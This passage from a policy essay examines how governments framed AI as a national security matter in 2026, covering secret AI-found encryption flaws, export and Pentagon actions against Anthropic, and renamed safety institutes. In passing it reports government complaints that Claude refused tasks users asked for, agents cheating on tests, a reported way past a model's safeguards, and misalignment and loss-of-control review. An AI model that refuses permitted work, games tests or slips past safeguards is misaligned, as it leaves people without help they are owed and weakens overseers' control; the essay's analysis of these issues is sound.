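There are also good reasons to keep benchmarks secret. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the score would mean little. Publishing questions based on unfixed flaws would also help attackers.

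The usual practice in computer security is to keep a flaw secret only until a fix exists, which would suit the encryption case well. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so a replacement is already available. However, there is no public date, or even a condition, for releasing the details.

### What the secrecy costs

Cryptographers normally trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. The companies cite this to justify their research, and it applies equally to the NSA's conclusions. An outside expert might find that the attack is less practical than officials believe, or that it also works on something they consider safe.

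Partial disclosure also caused harm. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. By then the government's warning had caused alarm, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, posted only one statement, which named no algorithms. He understands that the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they speak. Advisers on nuclear policy faced a similar choice after World War II.

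Secrecy may also protect less than officials hope. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters's sources noted that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Those estimates concern general ability, so they do not show when a Chinese laboratory would find these particular weaknesses. Three months would still help defenders, but only if they know what to fix. A long halt also stops American researchers from finding further weaknesses that a rival might find first.

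The proposed clearances would make this worse. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own research if the government classified it.

The NSA also has conflicting missions, since its codebreakers benefit when a weakness stays open and its defenders want everyone to fix it. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's complaint that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. In December the defenders seem to have prevailed, since the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had expected. But if private talks began in the summer, some months passed before the warning. The companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot work out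 how long the NSA knew.

Secret decisions also set no precedent. If officials reject a model because it can do something dangerous, its developer learns where the limit is, but other developers do not, and one of them may build a model with the same capability. No one can check whether officials treat companies equally, and a model from a company in favour with the administration could pass where a competitor's would fail. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask questions in closed session, which provides some oversight, but they can tell the public very little of what they hear.

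### Facts the government could publish

Most of these problems come from withholding facts that would be of little use to an attacker. The government could publish how many models it tested each year, how many it asked companies to change or delay, how long the requested delays were, and what general kinds of danger it found. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so monthly counts might reveal which one had a dangerous model and attract thieves. An annual total would largely avoid this.

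Officials could also publish the threshold for a covered model in general terms. They might say, for example, that a model qualifies if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, while keeping the test questions secret. The criteria for trusted partners do not need to be secret. Companies need them to know whether they are eligible, and publishing them would not reveal any weakness in a computer system.

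It is harder to decide whether to name the affected encryption methods. Naming them would show attackers where to look, and attackers may have more mathematical expertise than a typical target, such as a hospital. But Prince had already publicly identified the two most likely families, and the people who run computer systems need to know what to replace. By December, naming the families would probably have helped defenders more than attackers. The method of attack should stay secret until most important systems have moved to the new standards.

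The government could also state its legal authority for asking companies to pause research or hold back a model, and whether they were free to refuse. Disclosing this would not help anyone break a code, and without it a company cannot know whether it has received advice or an order.

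## Emergency powers used against AI companies and models

The companies that paused their encryption research may have been free to refuse, but earlier in 2026 the government had twice given Anthropic no such choice. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and excluded it from defence work. In June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement that led the company to shut down two of its models worldwide. Officials cited national security both times and relied on statutes that Congress had passed years earlier.

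Both cases involve the same company, so they cannot show how the government would treat a developer it was on good terms with. But they do test a central claim of securitization theory, that presenting something as a threat lets a government break rules it would otherwise have to obey.

### The June export order

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company that sells access online seldom knows its users' nationality, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone,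 which it did late that night.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble before the letter. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary. On the Monday after the shutdown, Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials in Washington. The department later let selected partners use the models. On June 30, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and public access to Fable 5 returned the same day.

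According to Reuters, which saw the letter, Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic said he gave no specific details of the concern in the letter. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. More than a month after the order, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear whether any third party had confirmed the researchers' findings.

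The order covered far more people than the reason for it did, since most foreigners do not work for Chinese or Russian military intelligence. But an order that relied on agents to identify themselves would not have worked, because a spy can open an account under a false name or from a friendly country. If a safeguard has failed, each day of access may matter. The government also had good reason not to publish the method for getting past the safeguards, but that does not justify withholding details from Anthropic, which would have to fix the problem.

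### The legal theory and the skipped procedure

The letter is a standard type that the Commerce Department can use under export rules to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security, a legal publication, says the government does not publish these letters and normally uses them for specific foreign customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. It calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

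The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the rule of "deemed exports", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner gets a reply from a model that stays on American servers. The government could answer that a person can get a model's help with a cyberattack without having a copy of it, so a control that ignored online access would miss much of the danger. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it does not settle whether the 2018 act already covers such access.

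The same act contains a slower procedure for controlling an emerging technology as a class, which requires federal agencies to consult each other and let the public comment. Lutnick's letter bypassed both this procedure and the voluntary tests in Executive Order 14409, although officials had not yet set up the tests.

Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had issued the order. Going to court was harder than usual because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger has to argue instead that the department had no power to issue the order or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, made the first argument on June 23, claiming that the directive "exceeds every source of statutory authority". A week later the government lifted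 the licence requirement, so a court has little reason to decide whether it was lawful.

### Why the government stopped the models

Security concerns most likely explain the June order. Anthropic itself had restricted an earlier Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks, so officials had grounds to take a report of failed safeguards seriously. They also relented within three weeks, after talks with the company's engineers. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to relent.

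Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity was a factor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the earlier dispute. Such feelings may explain why the government began with an order instead of a phone call, but no public evidence connects Michael to Lutnick's letter. The case for commercial rivalry is weaker. Amazon develops competing models, but it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it stood to lose from a shutdown.

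The order is also evidence that security framing does not always favour speed. Despite its warnings about losing to China, the administration took two of the most capable American models out of use for 18 days, without knowing at the start how long the halt would last. Anthropic did not object to such a power in principle. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) quotes the company as saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

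### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

The March dispute began over a contract, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

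In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump wrote on social media that the company was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from having "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letters followed on March 3. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

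Trump's post was a securitizing move against an American company, and federal agencies accepted it within hours. Even the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage lenders, announced that it would stop using Claude.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander cannot plan around a tool that may refuse a task in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this reasoning in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal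 Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable".

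### What the government could prove

The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access its models once they are running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future model. Lin found that any AI supplier poses the same risk, which left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

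She also examined the refusals. The main example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned how the military was using Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

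Other evidence suggests that officials did not believe their own claim that Anthropic was a danger. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin also thought the claim was inconsistent with the threat to use the Defense Production Act, because that law would have treated the company as essential. Her argument is weaker than she makes it sound, since an army can depend on a product and distrust its maker. But an army in that position would look for safeguards or a replacement, and Michael's email shows that he was still trying to buy from Anthropic.

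Officials skipped some of the steps Congress required for using this power. They had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures they had considered, but their notices didn't discuss any. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael provided it instead. Hegseth had announced the result and added, "This decision is final," three days before the date on Michael's memorandum, March 2.

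### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal information technology |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Latest ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
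| Reason for excluding Anthropic | Its public criticism of the government | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
| Prior notice | The Constitution required it | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The first concerns sabotage by "an adversary", which hardly describes an American supplier that openly insists on its terms. The second covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, so it could more easily apply to a company that builds refusals into its product. It also lets an agency head delay notice when there is an urgent national security interest. Hegseth's claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with his demand that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

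The disagreement about motive is more fundamental, because both courts were considering the same events. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during a war. Lin accepted that courts should defer to the government on security, but wrote that invoking it is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

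On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal that ruling as well.

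The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. The Pentagon had started to demand the same terms from every AI supplier, and any customer may stop buying a product that does not suit it. But the dispute does not explain why housing officials had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded he had no statutory authority to give. Hostility to a company that had argued in public better explains these wider measures, and both men expressed that hostility openly in their posts.

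Commercial rivalry probably mattered less. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, but the fact that OpenAI benefited is not evidence that it caused the decision. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations, whose members could face the same treatment.

Outsiders could examine the March decision much more closely than the June order because Anthropic sued within a week and the government eventually filed its entire record on the public docket. Lin took the public filing as a sign that secrecy had never been a reason to deny the company advance notice. The case also shows why publishing the evidence matters, since the claim about switching Claude off in battle did not hold up after Anthropic replied to it.

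### Other powers the government could use

Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose reporting duties on AI developers. The act also lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before others if this promotes the national defence. To control how a product is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Congress must renew most of these powers periodically.

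It is doubtful whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to remove limits from an AI model. The rules for priority orders normally let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are such terms, and that a retrained Claude would be a product it does not sell. The government could reply that a wartime law is of little use if suppliers can avoid it through their terms of sale.

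The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is better suited to keeping foreigners away from a model. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and can then block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The act does not require proof that a model's answers are exports, which was the weakness of the June order. But it exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. The exemption might also cover a chatbot's answers.

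Because the 1977 act depends on a foreign interest, it would not give the president a clear way to stop Americans from using a dangerous American model. The June order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from its other users. A company that checked passports could have kept the models running for Americans. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a power to block unsafe models, which would close this gap.

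## Which safety questions are dropped and who may still ask them

Governments rarely use export orders or blacklists to shape safety review. More often, they decide which harms reviewers look for, how much risk is acceptable and who sees the results. Reviewers can stop asking some questions even if review continues with more money and staff. For example, an AI system that treats job applicants unfairly harms them, but no enemy is behind it, so an agency looking for threats to the nation has little reason to test for unfair treatment.

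### Whether urgency lowers the standard

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race is leading armed forces to accept systems that ordinary safety engineering would reject. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is safe only relative to a level of risk that a society has agreed to accept.
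2. No society has agreed on such a level for AI.
3. AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have filled the gap with levels of their own, which they justify by a race with China and by speculative dangers to human existence.
4. The tests they propose cannot show that a system meets established military safety standards.

They conclude that armed forces are adopting AI below the standard they demand of other equipment, and that this weakens national security itself.

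The idea of an agreed level of risk comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers set similar limits for particular devices. A protective system at the lowest of four standard levels may fail up to one in every ten times it is needed, and a system at the highest level may fail at most once in 10,000. Starr thought experts should estimate the risk and a democratic society should decide whether to accept it.

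That is a good principle, but the history was less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. The American nuclear safety goals they cite date from 1983, about 25 years after the first commercial reactor. Military standards also leave room for urgency. MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, requires engineers to identify and reduce hazards but lets a sufficiently senior official accept a serious risk that remains. A general who fields an imperfect system because war is near may therefore be following the standard. However, the standard requires a description of the hazard and a signature accepting the risk, and a broad test of a model's abilities provides neither.

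The claim that nobody has set a limit on how much harm from AI is acceptable is well supported. Even the threshold in Executive Order 14409 only determines which models officials want to test.

Khlaaf and Myers West's account of who filled the gap is weaker. Many people who warn that AI could end human life want slower development and more testing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they lowered safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that these people changed the meaning of "safety" from preventing accidents to controlling the intentions of imagined future systems. They think this helped Vance to mock safety in the same speech in which he called for "reliable power plants", which depend on safety engineering. But Vance was arguing against regulation, and he would probably have done so however researchers defined "safety".

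In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". They compare general AI tests to certifying a "generic" vehicle, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Good scores on general tests such as puzzles provide little evidence of how a model will pick targets.

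This is right about weapons, but general tests are still useful. A safety case for a translation tool would not cover whether the model inside it can also find flaws in encryption. Khlaaf and Myers West treated dangerous capabilities as speculative in 2025, before AI companies found the weaknesses in cryptography. Armed forces need both kinds of test to learn how a system fails at its job and what else it can do.

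Whether urgency causes the lower standard is harder to establish. Khlaaf and Myers West's best American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It chose general capability tests, and the Pentagon followed it with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West also cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages despite poor accuracy in Arabic, and estimated the number of civilians in an area from cell phone data that missed children without phones. These cases show armies using weak tools in a hurry. But they reject human performance as a benchmark, so they cannot say whether tired human translators would have made fewer mistakes. They also do not identify a system that commanders used because of China even though it had failed a standard military test.

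### Whether survival talk defeats regulation

Abiri observes that officials and companies describe regulation as a handicap in a race with China, and he supports this with many quotations. He then claims that this framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival", which he thinks makes the argument against regulation "nearly irresistible".

Many of Abiri's quotations concern stakes lower than survival. Senator Cruz wanted to beat China by out-innovating it, and Trump complained that Biden's AI rules threatened "American technological leadership". The argument also did not prevail when the Senate voted on state AI laws. Abiri could answer that the framing has its effect earlier, by discouraging legislators from drafting strict bills at all. That may be true, but nobody can measure how many bills went undrafted.

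His quotations better support the conclusion that OpenAI and Anthropic asked for review by federal security experts, not an end to review. OpenAI told the White House that state laws could undermine national security, and in the same document it proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies on security matters. Anthropic wanted to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models. Outsiders would find such review harder to follow than a state law, which anyone can read and a court can enforce.

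China shows a similar pattern. Its regulators dropped from their 2023 rules a plan to license every generative AI service, a decision Abiri attributes partly to the AI race. They kept security assessments and checks for "core socialist values" because these protect the Communist Party's hold on power, which the Party treats as a security matter.

Abiri also questions whether giving up regulation would make a country safer, even if the race is real. He disputes each of the three claims that would have to be true for it to do so.

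| What would have to be true | Abiri's evidence against it | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of speed brings a lasting lead | During 2024, the American lead on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 | Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, and a short lead could matter if AI speeds up its own development |
| Safety rules cause serious delay | The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process | Even 9.9 months is a very long time in AI |
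| Arriving first brings more security than haste costs | Unregulated models would help hackers and terrorists everywhere | A rival that arrives first may be no more careful |

One of his own examples weakens his argument about delay. He points out that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, which shows that China is not a "wild west" but also that safety rules can slow a company down. He concedes that badly designed rules do this, citing American banking rules that added more than $50 billion a year to costs. His reply on security is the strongest of the three, since a lead over China does not protect anyone from a terrorist with an American model. But this reply is itself a national security argument, so it gives a government good reasons to test models for weapons and hacking risks and hardly any to test them for unfair treatment.

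### What the renamed institutes still test

The British government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities: capabilities that malicious people could use, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer restrain a system. The effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm and damage to democracy.

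On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, but Kyle said its work "won't change".

The American institute followed in June, when Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute has since changed its name again because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current duties.

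| Harm | Britain, 2023 | Britain, since February 2025 | United States, current duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Still in scope | Not listed |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Excluded | Not listed |
| Damage to democracy, psychological harm | Listed | Not mentioned | Not listed |
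| Hidden flaws in rivals' models | Not singled out | Tests cover models from any country | Listed |

Both countries still cover harms that an enemy or a criminal could cause. Loss of control requires neither, but Britain kept it by describing it as a security risk. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The American list does not include loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to include any danger that nobody has yet observed. Staff at the American center have still written about AI agents that cheat on tests, so the omission is not a ban on the subject.

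Kyle also told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 policy paper, but it may still describe the team's work fairly, since the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said that its focus had been on security from the start. If the team had done little on bias, the renaming mainly withdrew a commitment to work on it and ended little existing work.

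In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department deal with bias, for instance through a scheme that supports technical remedies. He did not say that anyone there would test leading models before release. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) raises a separate concern that the safety institute's partnership with defence scientists would draw it towards military uses of models that are easy to attack.

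Some observers saw little change in the United States. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the new center as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". This is partly right, because the institute already did security work before it was renamed. In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the institute had set up a task force with defence, energy and intelligence agencies to study AI's effects on national security and public safety. The amount of other work alongside it did change.

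The American center remains fairly open. It conducts unclassified evaluations, and NIST's list of its work includes published assessments and a draft guide open for public comment until February 22, 2027. But most of the recent assessments that name a model concern Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's. The center's priorities in March 2026, according to NIST (2026), included spreading AI through the American economy and tracking competition with China. The public can therefore learn more from the center about the faults of foreign models than about those of American ones.

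### Exclusions written into European law

European law drops some safety questions when AI is used for defence or national security. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened an AI treaty for signature the same year. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

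Under the AI Act, regulators can act if a police force uses unreliable face recognition software, but not if an intelligence service has the same software built for its exclusive use, although the errors may do the same harm to the person it misidentifies. The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for purposes such as national security, so a general commercial model stays under the act even if intelligence services are among its customers.

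These exclusions are poor evidence that the recent security framing of AI changed anything. The EU's treaties already left national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 put defence outside its work. Governments would very likely have insisted on both exclusions even if nobody had spoken of an AI race. But the exclusions give agencies more reason to label their systems national security tools, because an agency that can do so avoids questions that other agencies have to answer.

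### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, three days after the order on secret testing, Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, which told American security agencies to adopt AI faster. It is the closest thing to a direct test of Khlaaf and Myers West's prediction. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors pressed ahead with little regard for human oversight. He told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".

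Trump still requires the security agencies to test AI systems. The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must carry out "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification", the military method that Khlaaf and Myers West accuse others of abandoning. He gave officials 120 days to submit standard ways of doing this. He defined controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, so the security agencies must still ask a version of the loss-of-control question, which is missing from the American center's list. He did not set a limit on how often a system may fail.

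The memorandum also replaced a 2024 directive from President Biden. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, notes that Biden's directive came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC objects that Trump provided no equivalent, but he ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could restore some of these safeguards. He also ordered a classified annex, and outsiders cannot know what exceptions it contains.

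*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more favorable to the memorandum. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" and approves of making commanders responsible for how they use AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, notes that Biden's approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests, whereas Trump's moves testing into the security agencies and makes it a term of the contract. A contract term is stronger than a voluntary test, since an agency can refuse to buy. But under this arrangement, those who may ask whether a system is safe are mainly commanders, agency heads and their suppliers. Horowitz doubts that the arrangement works unless the officials in charge respect outside checks, and he wants Congress to continue its oversight.

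### Auditors and evaluators from outside

Outside review nevertheless grew in the second half of 2026. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December they accepted deadlines. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by the end of the year each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for the controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

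The Accord carries no penalties, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that oversees the Accord. Financial auditors also work for the firms they examine, but laws define what they must check and publish. Unless AI auditors get similar rules, the Accord will add safety review but little external scrutiny, which requires people who answer to neither the companies nor the government and are free to publish.

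Some evaluators have come closer to that. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements under which METR and three other groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

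METR has already used its freedom to criticize. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". People outside both the company and the government can therefore still ask about loss of control and publish their answers. But they do so with the company's permission, which it could withdraw if it disliked those answers.

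Government testing is less open. On September 9, ARI (2026), which had welcomed the American center, joined others in asking Trump to publish the framework behind his June order on testing models. They supported the review but objected to its confidentiality. The evaluators had gotten private companies to let them publish while the government was still keeping its own procedures confidential.

### Other reasons to sideline review

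Commercial interest explains some of the narrowing better than security does. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a May draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. Trump delayed signing after objections from industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, and the final order allows 30 days. The security argument was the same in both versions, so it doesn't explain the cut. The account of the lobbying comes from one consultant, but it fits what companies stood to lose from a three-month wait. Abiri himself concludes that the case against regulation persists because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story, so the security framing explains less of its persistence.

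Opposition to regulation itself explains more. When Lutnick renamed the American institute, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He was accusing his predecessors of using security as a pretext for regulation, which is nearly the reverse of what Abiri describes. The word "censorship" also points to a separate dispute, in which many American conservatives regard work on AI bias as political control of speech. Trump's June memorandum mentions bias only to forbid agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias". This dispute is a more likely reason for dropping bias tests than the burden on companies, since a company would surely rather be tested for discrimination than hand over an unreleased model for a month.

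But the administration kept the tests for cyberattacks and weapons and later added more, which it would have had no reason to do if it simply disliked regulation. The most likely explanation is that hostility to regulation reduced the amount of review, and the security framing protected the part that dealt with enemies.

Biden's record supports this reading. His administration also treated AI as a national security matter and set up the 2024 task force, but it kept its rules on rights and discrimination. Attention to security did not displace other questions while the people in charge still wanted them asked. The British case is harder to interpret. A Labour government with no general objection to regulation dropped questions about bias but kept those about loss of control, which suggests that the security framing itself affects which questions are dropped. But Kyle announced the change only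 days after Vance's speech in Paris, alongside an agreement with Anthropic meant to help the British economy, so relations with Washington and investment may have mattered to him as much as security.

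## Treating AI as a threat to humanity rather than to a nation

Britain kept loss of control on its list of AI dangers by classifying it as a security risk. But an AI system that nobody could restrain would endanger other countries as well as the one that built it, and some researchers want governments to treat advanced AI as a threat to humanity. They hope rivals who see a shared danger will hold back together instead of racing. There is some historical support for this hope, though less than its advocates suggest. Governments could also abuse an emergency declared for humanity's sake, as they could any other.

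### Why states are easier to rally than humanity

The theory behind this hope comes from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). The Copenhagen School had mostly studied what it calls the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups deal with each other. It expected most securitization to happen there, partly because such groups can easily present each other as threats. It is also hard to find an audience for claims about the whole world, because humanity has no equivalent of the national parliament that a minister could warn about a neighbouring army.

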